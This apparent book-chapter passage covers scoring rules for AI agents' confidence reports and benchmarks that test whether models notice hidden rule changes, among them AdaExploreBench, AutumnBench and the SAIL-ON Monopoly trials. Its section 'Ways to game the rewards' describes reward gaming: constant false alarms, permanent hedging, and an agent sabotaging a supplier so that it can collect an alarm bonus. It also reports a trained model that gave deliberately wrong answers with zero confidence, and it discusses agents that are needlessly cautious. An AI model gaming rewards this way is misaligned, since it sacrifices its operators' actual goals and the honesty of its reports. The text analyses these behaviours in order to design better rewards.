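An alarm is all or nothing, but the agent could also report the probability that its old model still holds. A proper scoring rule gives the agent its best expected score when it reports what it really believes. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, trace the idea to attempts to make forecasters honest, with weather forecasting among the early uses. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. If the agent states a probability q, its Brier score is

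(q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the old model holds and 0 if it has failed. Lower is better.

To prove that the rule is proper, let p be the agent's true belief. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its true belief. If its belief is 80%, its expected loss is 0.16 when it reports 80%, 0.1825 when it reports 95%, and 0.25 when it reports 50%.

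Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a, an agent that believed 80% would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 80% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

The Brier score can be built from many alarm bonuses. Suppose there is a separate alarm bet for every possible threshold t, with a reward of 1 for a true alarm and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a false one. An agent that states a probability s of change is in effect accepting every bet with a threshold below s. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty remains a best policy under any non-negative weighting of such bets. If each bet has weight 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − s)² after a change and −s² otherwise. This is the negative of the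 Brier score, plus 1 whenever a change has happened.

Other weightings penalize some mistakes more than others. The Brier score penalizes overstating a belief by 15 points as much as understating it by 15. Tan and colleagues also use a rule that gives a reward of q if the statement is true and q + ln(1 − q) if it is false. For an agent that believes 80%, the expected penalty under this rule is about three times as large for saying 95% as for saying 65%. The agent still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its true belief. The rule would suit the shop, where too much confidence in the old model leads to the loss of 30.

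### Paying for every prediction

The Brier score can be used this way only if someone knows whether the old model still holds. The designer of a simulated shop knows, but in a real shop it may be months before anyone does, and people may disagree about whether a model that predicts a late rate of 10% has "failed" when the rate is 12%. It is easier to score the agent's predictions of the deliveries. Before each delivery, the agent states the probability that it will be late. Afterwards, the agent loses −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to what happened.

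In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid set out a general approach based on scoring successive predictions. He called it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he requires that every forecast come before its outcome and that the assessment depend only on the forecasts actually issued and what happened. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* contrasts this with cross-validation, where a model may learn from later data and then predict earlier data. Cross-validation would spoil a test of detection, because the model could learn about the new haulier from deliveries made after the switch.

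After the shop's late rate rises to 40%, an agent that still predicts 10% loses on average

−0.4 ln 0.1 − 0.6 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.98

per delivery, while an agent that predicts 40% loses 0.67. The stubborn agent pays the difference, 0.31, for every delivery until it revises its model. This is the same 0.31 by which the CUSUM score rises on average per delivery after the change. An agent that wrongly switches to 40% while the supplier is still reliable pays 0.23 extra per delivery, so the log score penalises false alarms without a separate rule for them.

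*On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that the losses sum to −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of observations. The difference between two agents' totals is therefore a log-likelihood ratio, the same measure of evidence that CUSUM uses.

In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk describe this comparison as a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each outcome at odds that the forecaster considers fair. If the gambler's forecasts are better, the money grows. Suppose the forecaster keeps predicting a 10% chance of a late delivery and the gambler believes it is 40%. Each late delivery multiplies the gambler's money by 4, and each on-time delivery multiplies it by 2/3. After the nine deliveries that set off the CUSUM alarm earlier, five of them late, the gambler has about £202. Dawid and Vovk suggest measuring how well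 the forecasts fit as 1 divided by the gambler's highest total, so a small value, here about 0.005, counts against the forecaster.

The log score is infinite if something happens that the agent called impossible. If the agent reserves 1% for unlisted outcomes, much as the block-stacking robot's rule reserved 5%, its penalty is about 0.01 higher for each ordinary delivery and 4.6 when the first half-empty crate arrives. But this helps only if the test scores predictions about the contents of the crates. Like low regret, a good log score doesn't prove that the agent noticed a change.

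### When to stop making commitments

If p is the agent's confidence in the old model, signing the contract is better than placing small orders when

10p − 30(1 − p) > 6p,

which means p > 30/34, or about 88%. At 95% confidence the contract is worth 8.0 and small orders 5.7. At 80% the contract is worth 2.0 and small orders 4.8. A fall from 95% to 80% should therefore reverse the agent's choice, even though it still thinks the old model is probably right.

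One late delivery is enough to cause such a fall. It lowers the agent's confidence from 95% to 83%, which is too low for the contract. The alarm in the earlier example required a 75% probability of change, but the contract becomes a mistake when that probability passes 12%. The agent should therefore stop signing contracts long before it has grounds to announce that the supplier has changed. This caution need not last long, because two on-time deliveries in a row would raise its confidence from 80% to 90%.

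The calculation so far leaves out what the agent learns from small orders. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. If a developer can't undo the building, and later information may show that it was a mistake, leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps the choice open until that information arrives. Economists call this extra value option value.

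The shop example includes option value if the payoffs are split equally between two seasons and one season of small orders reveals whether the supplier has changed. The agent can then sign a contract for the second season only if the supplier is still reliable. This plan earns 3 + 5 = 8 if the old model holds and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth 8p.

| Confidence in the old model | Sign now | Small orders throughout | Small orders first, then decide |
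|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Signing immediately is now best only above 30/32, or about 94%. At 90%, the agent would sign under the simpler calculation, but waiting a season is better. Signing would reveal the supplier's late rate just as quickly, but the agent could no longer act on it. A season of deliveries gives imperfect information, so the right threshold is between 88% and 94%. If the supplier will not repeat the offer, waiting loses its advantage and the threshold is 88% again.

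### Ways to game the rewards

An agent may find ways to earn these rewards without becoming better at noticing change. The simplest is to raise the alarm in every run. With a bonus b = 1 for a correct alarm and a penalty c = 3 for a false one, this earns an average of 0.6 per run if 90% of runs contain a change, but loses an average of 1 per run if only half do. For constant alarms to lose reward on average, the share of runs with a change has to stay below c / (b + c), which is 75% here.

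An agent can also avoid being proved wrong by making vague predictions. "Conditions may be shifting" fits any outcome, so the designer has to ask for probabilities of specific events. The agent can still be vague by always answering 50%, which guarantees a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An agent that reports 95% or 5%, and believes it, expects a score below 0.05. As Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, proper scores reward sharp forecasts as well as accurate probabilities.

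Permanent hedging is harder to expose with the log score. Suppose an agent always predicts that 25% of deliveries will be late, and the late rate rises from 10% to 40% halfway through a test of 100 deliveries. Compared with an agent that always knows the true rate, the hedger loses about 6.3. A detector that takes 15 deliveries to notice the change, with no false alarms, loses about 4.7, and random variation could easily hide the difference. In a test of 1,000 deliveries, the hedger loses about 63 and the detector still loses about 4.7. Long stable periods therefore help expose hedging, even when the designer cares only about the change.

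A more dangerous strategy is to cause the change. If the supplier puts customers who cancel orders at the back of the queue, an agent can cancel some orders, wait for the late deliveries, and collect the alarm bonus. The Brier score doesn't remove this incentive. An honest agent expects to lose p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it is completely unsure and zero when it is certain, so it can improve its score by breaking the old model on purpose and then truthfully reporting the failure.

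Tan and colleagues observed the equivalent behaviour in a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. When they rewarded it with the Brier score alone, it correctly answered 0.03% of the easiest questions in one mathematics dataset, against 95% when they rewarded only correct answers. The log score had a similar effect. Being sure that an answer is wrong is easier than knowing how likely it is to be right, and some of the trained models gave answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence.

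Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding 1 for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest model then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which grows with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence. The balance between the two parts matters. With twice the weight on the Brier score, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative below 50%, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is better than an honest attempt. In one of Tan and colleagues' datasets, a model trained with the double weight got 54% fewer of the hard questions right than one trained only for correctness, and 16% fewer of the easy ones.

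For the shop, this suggests combining profit with a Brier score of small weight k. A single report can gain at most k/4 from turning complete uncertainty into certainty, so sabotage isn't worthwhile if it reduces the shop's profit by more than that. But the possible gain grows with the number of reports. The designer also has to be careful with the version of the Brier score built from alarm bets. It gives an honest agent s² on average, where s is the probability of change, so the agent earns most when a change is certain. Adding the extra 1 when the old model survives would instead encourage the agent to avoid anything new.

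If an agent can influence the event, no proper scoring rule can remove every incentive to do so. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability, p. An honest agent's expected score must touch that line where p equals the report and lie above it everywhere else. If the honest score were the same for every p, the line would also have to be level, and dishonest reports would score just as well. The safest remedy in a designed test is to score the agent only on changes it can't affect. Outside such tests the problem remains open, and Xu and colleagues list the feedback between forecasts and the events they predict as a subject that needs further work.

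An agent may also seek out whatever is easiest to predict. If it is rewarded only by the log score, it does best with a supplier that is always late, because it can predict every delivery perfectly. The agent's loss would then be zero, compared with 0.33 per delivery for a reliable supplier that is late 10% of the time. The designer can remove this advantage by subtracting a well-informed forecaster's loss on the same deliveries from the agent's loss.

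Finally, an agent can be too cautious. One that never signs contracts avoids the loss of 30, but at 95% confidence it gives up 2.3 on average compared with signing. Stable runs reveal this forgone reward, provided they include some contracts that the agent should sign. The designer can also test for excess caution by varying the stakes. If a failed contract lost only 5 instead of 30, signing would beat small orders above 56% confidence. At 80% confidence, a well-calibrated agent should sign that contract and refuse the original one. An agent that refuses both is avoiding contracts regardless of the stakes.

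### Should designers pay for detection separately?

Supporters of outcome-only reward can point out that every method of gaming in the last section, except excessive caution, exploits a reward for something other than profit. Profit already includes the cost of bad contracts, and a warning adds to it only what the agent gains by acting on that warning. Rewarding profit alone also doesn't require anyone to define a change. If the agent sees enough runs, including the rare disastrous ones, it should learn to be careful at 80% without a reward for reporting its doubts.

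This argument depends on having enough runs. When the contract failed in a fifth of runs, it took more than 90 to separate the careful agent from the reckless one, and rarer failures would require more. Supporters would also have to show that agents trained only on results remain careful when they meet a kind of change they didn't see in training. Damani and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Training on correctness alone made a model's stated confidence less accurate on new kinds of questions, while adding the Brier score made it more accurate. But those questions had fixed answers, so the experiment did not test whether the model would notice a change.

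Supporters of a separate reward for admitting model failure have to show that it improves the agent's decisions as well as its reports. An agent might learn to report correctly that there is an 80% chance its model has failed, and still act on the model by signing the contract. Supporters also have to show that the reward doesn't make the agent worse at its ordinary work or lead it to cause the changes it reports.

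A separate reward for the agent's reports is easier to justify when other people rely on them. The owner planning a second shop needs to know that the supplier has become unreliable, but the agent's profit can't reward that warning if the agent would have placed the same small orders anyway. The designer would have to count the owner's losses in the outcome or reward the report directly. When nobody else uses the reports, the case for a separate reward is weaker and depends on whether the extra feedback helps the agent learn from fewer runs.

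## Experiments that change the rules without notice

An agent can notice a change and still choose badly, or choose well without noticing it. To find out how often each happens, researchers change one rule of a simulated world partway through a test and record both what the agent reports and how much reward it receives.

### SAIL-ON and the Monopoly trials

In 2019, DARPA announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that tried this across several simulated worlds. Doctor and colleagues took their definition of novelty as a violated assumption from this programme, and they also set out its eight-level hierarchy of changes. Changes to objects, agents and actions concern single things, while changes to relations and interactions concern several things at once. Changes to rules, goals and events are the most complex. At each level, the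 change can be a new class, attribute or representation. In the shop, a storm that closes the roads would count as an event, because no agent chose it.

Some SAIL-ON teams invented the changes, and others built the agents without knowing what would change. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked for Monopoly. Each trial had 100 games against three simple computer players. The evaluators introduced one change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. They could change, for example, the rent on a property with a hotel, the number of properties in a colour set or the order of properties on the board. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change.

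The agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues looked one move ahead and rated each resulting position with a formula that used the current rents, the dice odds and similar values. It won 76.5% of games when nothing had changed. After changes, its detection rate was a poor guide to its success:

| Type of change | Trials with correct detection | Best rival | Games won | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
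| Hard changes of class, such as new kinds of property or action | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Medium changes of attribute, such as rents | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Hard changes of representation, such as the position of properties | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent could win without reporting a change partly because it read some of the game's values directly from the current state. If the evaluators moved a property, the agent's formula could use the new position without the agent reporting a change. A new class of property or action is harder to handle because the formula may have no term for it. That would explain why the agent detected hard class changes twice as often as its best rival but won fewer games. This explanation is hard to check because the evaluators kept the details of the changes secret.

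Whether a change helps or hurts also affects how easily an agent notices it. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for changing simple grid worlds while an agent is still learning. Suppose the agent has learned to fetch a yellow key to open a door. In a "barrier" change, the door starts to need two keys. In a "delta" change, it needs a blue key instead, so the best route is about as long as before. In both cases the old routine fails at the door, a clear sign that something is wrong. In a "shortcut" change, the door no longer needs a key at all. The old routine still works, so an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key forever.

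### AdaExploreBench

The Monopoly trials compared whole agents, so they could not show which part of an agent had failed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hidden rules, then removed one difficulty at a time.

The benchmark has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one episode, the model plays a production supervisor deciding how to handle a work order. Its options, from the weakest intervention to the strongest, are to keep the current schedule, move the order within the same production line, authorise overtime, or reroute the order to another line. The model sees eight measurements for each order, but only three determine the best action. At the start, these are the labour hours remaining, the expected time until a machine recovers and the trend in the line's output. More labour hours or a longer recovery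 call for a stronger intervention, and rising output calls for a weaker one.

The three measurements combine in one of four ways. Here x is a measurement scaled between −1 and 1, and m is how far x is past a threshold in the direction that calls for stronger action.

| Rule family | Evidence for a stronger action |
|---|---|
| Additive | A weighted sum, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ |
| Conjunctive | The smallest of m₁, m₂ and m₃, so every condition has to hold |
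| Disjunctive | The largest of m₁, m₂ and m₃, so one condition is enough |
| Lexicographic | The first m in a fixed order of priority that is clearly positive or negative, or the last one if none is |

The model is given these four definitions but isn't told which family applies, which measurements matter, or whether the rule will change. It decides 96 cases, in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it can create up to 16 cases of its own, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would have earned. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice but stays in the same family. A new measurement replaces one of the three in the rule, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. In the factory, forecast machine downtime replaces expected recovery time, and rising output now calls for a stronger intervention.

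Wang and colleagues also hide part of the history. After the model decides a batch of cases, they remove the cases and its choices from view and leave only the rewards. A run of poor rewards is a sign that the rule may have changed, but the model has to probe to find out how. Its earlier probes remain visible, but their results may no longer be correct.

To measure understanding separately from performance, Wang and colleagues ask the model to name the relevant measurements and their directions just before the change and again at the end. They then hide each exchange from the model so that it doesn't hint at a change. The change recognition score compares the differences between the two answers with the real changes. It falls when the model misses a change or reports a wrong one.

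The main performance score is calibrated accuracy. If p is the model's average reward, scaled so that the worst action in each case earns 0 and the best earns 1, and b is what random choices would earn on the same scale, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b).

Random choices therefore score 0% on average, and perfect choices score 100%. For example, a model that earns 0.8 where random choices would earn 0.5 scores 60%.

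Wang and colleagues tested eight models in the default setting and seven of them in three others. One of these settings removed the change, another left the decided cases in view, and the third required the model to probe before every batch. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Default | No change in the rule | Decided cases kept in view | Forced probing | Change recognition (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
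| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

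Wang and colleagues report that, on average across six models, removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points and keeping the decided cases in view raised it by 9.4. Across all seven models in the table, the average gains are 5.3 and 10.3 points.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. The weakest models gained almost nothing from a stable rule, because they had barely learned the original one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Sol was already close to the best it could do. It also probed 99 distinct cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't, so it may have coped with the change by probing more. Calibrated accuracy doesn't penalise extra probes, but in a shop, where each probe might be a real order from a doubtful supplier, that much probing could be expensive.

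Keeping old cases in view is also risky, because some of them show the old rule. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse when it could see them. It cut its probing from 42 cases to 17 and almost never repeated an old probe after the change, though repeating one would have shown that its evidence was out of date.

The extra evidence helped models choose better actions but did not help them recognise the change. Average change recognition across the seven models fell from 22.6% to 20.7%. Forced probing raised it to 26.1% but lowered calibrated accuracy by 1.4 points. As in the Monopoly trials, a benchmark that measured only performance or only recognition would have led to a different conclusion about what helped.

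### Why more probing did not guarantee better results

Across the eight models, those that probed more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that probing improves decisions, or that more capable models probe more. The forced-probing setting, which helps separate these explanations, raised the average number of distinct probes from about 43 to 63 per episode, with little benefit. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probing and lost 2.8 points, and GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9. In the default setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash probed the most, at 113 cases, but scored 14 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash, which probed 88.

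Wang and colleagues suspect that the models choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly. In their case study of the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol designed a good experiment but did not draw the right conclusion from it. After the change, the model probed two cases that differed only in the trend in output. Switching the trend from falling to rising raised the reward for authorising overtime from −0.08 to 0.12 and lowered the reward for the weaker option of moving the order within its line from 0.67 to 0.51. Rising output now favoured stronger action, the reverse of the old rule. Yet in the next batch, the model chose the strongest intervention for an order on a line with sharply falling output, as the old rule would suggest. This earned −0.33, while moving the order within its line would have earned 0.5. At the end, GPT-6 Sol correctly named the new measurement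 but still gave the old direction for output.

This pattern was common. Across all models, the final reports correctly identified 33.5% of the added and removed measurements but only 10.8% of the reversals. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a reversal counts only if the model gives the right direction both before and after. The reversals may also conflict more with common sense. Three people rated 40 of the episodes for plausibility, and they gave favourable ratings to the replaced measurements 94% of the time but to the reversals only 78%. Outside the benchmark, there are good reasons to expect falling output to call for action, so a model may need more evidence to drop that assumption.

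In 36% of episodes, the models gave exactly the same report before and after the change. The figure was 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 66% for GPT-6 Luna. Among the six models that had learned a useful amount about the first rule, calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each model was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. They had only 40 to 56 cases in which to recover, so they might have recovered fully with more.

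AdaExploreBench has no measure of false alarms. Wang and colleagues calculate change recognition only for episodes that contain a change, and in the stable setting they ask for a single report at the end. A model that often wrongly inferred changes in a stable world would lose points only if it also chose worse actions. Asking for two reports in the stable episodes too would make it possible to measure false alarms with little extra work.

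### AutumnBench

Wang and colleagues did not test people on their episodes, so it is unclear how hard the task is for a human. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, recruited 517 people to compare with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. In their test protocol, WorldTest, participants, human or model, first explore a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. They then face a task that depends on what they have learned.

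AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds of coloured cells, including simple arcade games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tasks. In one, the participant watches a sequence of frames and chooses what a covered part of the last frame contains. In another, it has to bring part of the grid to a target state. In the third, change detection, one rule changes during the second phase, and the participant has to identify when.

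The designers define the moment of change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. In AutumnBench, one such observation is enough in principle to detect the change, whereas the agent in the shop had to accumulate evidence because a late delivery was always possible. The participant must still know the rules well and do something that exposes the change. A program that acted at random exposed it within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but never in two of the worlds.

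When participants believe they have seen the change, they stop the world, look back through the frames and pick the one where it happened. They score 1 for the right frame or the one just before it, and 0 for anything earlier. If they pick a later frame, the score is

1.377 / (1 − x e^(−x)) − 1.178,

where x is the time of the chosen frame divided by the true time of the change. A frame twice as late as the true one scores about 0.71, and one five times as late scores about 0.25. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the choice. False alarms are therefore worse than very late answers, which gives a cautious participant a reason to wait. Since participants can look back before they choose, the score also measures how well they date the change rather than how quickly they notice it. It is not a measure of detection delay in the sense of the CUSUM theory.

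The human score over all three tasks was 90.2%, and the best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. Each problem had 20 human attempts, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score to represent an engaged participant rather than one who made little effort. On tasks scored only 0 or 1, the human score for a problem is 1 if about a quarter of the attempts succeed. The models had one attempt at each problem. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between a typical person and a typical run of a model, though this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

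Warrier and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. It raised the best overall score to 39.9%, with 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on the covered frames. On change detection it scored 19.8%, slightly below o3's 22.2%. Across the six models, overall AutumnBench scores correlated closely with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but change-detection scores barely correlated with them. This suggests that models can improve at other tasks without getting better at detecting changes, though six models are too few to be sure. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores no longer show what AI can do.

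### Resets, waiting and rules that survive contradiction

Resets made up about 12.5% of people's actions, and watching without acting made up about another 12.5%. For each of the five original models, the two combined made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet used no resets in 31 of the 43 worlds.

People also seemed to use resets to run experiments. After a reset, they tended to repeat much of what they had done before. Repeating a sequence with one change shows what that change does. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence of actions, the average similarity was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues point out that they have not shown that resets cause the better scores. To test this, they would have to take resets away from people or make models use them.

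Warrier and colleagues also report that models often kept a rule after noticing evidence against it, especially in the task with covered frames. The world's rules don't change in that task, so the models were failing to correct a mistaken rule rather than failing to respond to a change. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how such a mistake can arise. A blue cell moved on its own, partly at random. Claude pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move, and wrote down that the left key moved it right and the other three keys moved it left. Its notes from this phase don't mention waiting for a step, which would have shown that the cell moved without any key. In the second phase, it saw the cell move up and down with no key pressed. It noted that this was "Different from exploration phase where I only saw horizontal movement", then spent several frames looking for a regular cycle in the random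 movement.

The finding is based on a reading of the models' notes, with no count of how often the behavior occurred. But it fits what GPT-6 Sol did in the factory a year later, when it obtained evidence of the reversal but kept the old direction. In both cases, the model already had the evidence, so more exploration alone would not have solved the problem.

### When the scene changes but the rules do not

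An agent can also make the opposite mistake of discarding a rule that still holds because its surroundings look different. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 20 text games whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one, the player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. Agents play each game five or ten times and can carry over what they learn. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same.

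To measure the effect of the new scenery, Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that repeated the same scene every time. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt with repeated scenes but 2.2 with new ones. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 4.1 and 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster with new scenes. The game records show differences in play that may explain these results. In a game with a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from the beginning. Some weaker agents remembered the menu position of a successful choice and selected that position again after the menu had changed.

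An agent could score well on AdaExploreBench by re-learning everything whenever anything looks different, but it would do badly in these games. Testing an agent on both kinds of change would show whether it can tell a new rule from an old rule in a new setting.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked as well as or better than four methods that condense the record into lessons, routines or revised instructions. A condensed lesson can be wrong, and condensing may have removed the evidence against it. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, a method called EvoTest instructed the agent to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With Claude Opus 5, however, EvoTest reached higher peak and average scores than the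 full record, although agents with the full record improved more between their early and late attempts.

The best of the 21 to 30 human participants in each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra, which both used the same general-purpose agent software. But Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the people over all attempts, 61.0 against 53.5. People varied their strategies more, which produced both higher peaks and more poor attempts. After scoring lower than on their previous attempt, the three best people in each game set a new personal record on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

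### Separating memory, belief and planning

An agent that fails after its world changes may have forgotten the original world, failed to update its beliefs, or updated them and planned badly. Sinha's *MapShift* proposes a benchmark that tries to separate these three causes. The agent first explores a world without being given a task. The designer then changes the world's distances, the connections between places, how it responds to actions, or what the things in it mean. The agent answers questions about the altered world, plans in it and adapts to it. Each altered world is paired with an unaltered one, so the designer can compare the agent's performance in both to see how much of its difficulty comes from the change.

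Sinha argues that tests in the unaltered world understate the value of updating beliefs. In a check with fixed, programmed behaviour, the measured advantage of updating was 0.102 in the original world, 0.304 after a change in connections and 0.724 after a change in meaning. The ranking of methods on planning tasks also sometimes reversed. An agent that remembers a map perfectly can plan well in the original world without updating its beliefs, so a test there can't distinguish it from an agent that would notice a blocked corridor. The check tested whether the benchmark can separate these abilities, not how well current AI models perform.

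Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the ranking of models changed with the kind of disturbance in their grid game. The player must collect three keys and leave by a door, but sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. In the main test, conditions such as slipperiness can change every 25 steps, and the game moves the player elsewhere every 50 steps. After 100 steps, the player's movements become less reliable and using its sensors carries a larger penalty.

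They then switched off all the disturbances and brought them back one at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because the moves gave it extra views of the map. GPT-5 mini did better when such moves were rare. Faster-spreading hazards badly hurt Gemini 3 Flash's results but had much less effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. These comparisons used only five games per setting, so one game shifts the success rate by 20 percentage points. The main test had 50 games per grid size, but even there chance could explain some of the reversals. On the 8 × 8 grid, Gemini 3 Flash won 42% of games and Gemini 3 Pro won 28%, a gap of about one and a half standard errors.

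The players' actions are more informative. All the models except Qwen3 did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then nearly stopped, even though conditions kept changing. This strategy suits a fixed map, but in a changing world it leaves the player relying on whatever it happens to see along the way, although the game's log can include a notice that the environment has shifted.

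### What a planned change can establish

A designer who plans a change knows its cause and timing. In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues could run the same model with and without the change and attribute the average difference to it. They could also line up the episodes at the moment of change and measure the 27-point fall. The owner of a live shop would seldom know when the supplier switched hauliers, and a drop in profit might have several causes at once. The designer also knows the true rule, so they can mark an agent's report immediately.

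The drawback of this control is that every change comes from a short list. The tests also differ in how much the agent, or its builder, knows about that list.

| Test | What changes | What the agent or its builder knows |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly in SAIL-ON | One feature of the game per trial | The builder knows that a change will come, but not which |
| AdaExploreBench | One measurement replaced and another reversed | The agent doesn't know whether the rule will change |
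| AutumnBench | One rule of a grid world | The agent knows that one rule will change, but not which or when |
| Grid game | Conditions, position, hazards and the player's own abilities | The agent knows that the world may change, and the log can announce some changes |

In AutumnBench, the agent knows there is a change and only has to find it. This is easier than suspecting a change unprompted, which makes the models' low scores more striking. In AdaExploreBench, the agent must also suspect the change, but the changes all have the same form and come near the middle of the episode. Wang and colleagues also provide 1,000 training episodes from the same generator. A model trained on them could raise its score by learning this pattern, as Genewein and colleagues' networks did with regular jumps. A designer would need to test the model on changes of other forms and at other times to find out whether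 it had become better at noticing change in general. SAIL-ON partly avoided this problem by keeping its changes secret, so that builders could not prepare for particular ones.

Even unfamiliar combinations in AdaExploreBench use only the eight measurements on the screen. When one of the three relevant measurements stops mattering, another of the eight always replaces it, and the model can already probe that one. The task therefore never requires the model to consider an unmeasured cause.

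## Experiments that add new evidence

An agent's information can change while the world stays the same. Researchers study this by changing the evidence they give a language model and checking whether its conclusions change correctly.

### Revising, withdrawing and checking

The most familiar operation is revising a belief when evidence contradicts it. For example, if the shop's record lists 40 sacks of rice but a clerk counts 25, the agent should trust the record less.

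Withdrawing support for a belief differs from adding evidence against it. Suppose the agent chose a supplier because a trade magazine ranked it first, and the magazine then retracts the ranking. The retraction isn't evidence that the supplier is bad. If the supplier also has the lowest prices, the agent may still be right to use it.

Sometimes no new information arrives, and the agent has to check whether an old fact still holds. For example, if it has a year-old note that the supplier's depot opens on Saturdays, it should phone to confirm before sending a van.

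The standard of comparison for all three is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the agent is 90% confident in the stock record. A clerk's count disagrees with a correct record 5% of the time and with a wrong one 80% of the time, because some clerks just copy the recorded figure. If the count disagrees, the probability that the record is correct becomes

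(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36.

If the clerk then admits counting the wrong shelf, the count has no bearing on the record and the agent's confidence should return to 90%. If the owner insists that the record is wrong, but would insist just as firmly if it were right, the insistence is not evidence either way and the agent's belief should not change. To judge the old note about the depot's hours, the agent needs to know how often such facts change. If one depot in ten changes its hours each year, a three-year-old note deserves about 73% confidence.

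### When the model knows how strong the evidence is

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares language models with exact Bayesian calculations. In its simulation, ProteinWorld, a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. It is given the starting probability of each class and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. At each step it chooses one of six experiments, sees the result and states a new probability for every class.

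Filbry and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p / q),

where p is the correct probability of each class and q is the model's. The result is the extra log loss that the model should expect from using its own probabilities. For the shop's agent that never revised its 10% late rate, it was 0.31 per delivery.

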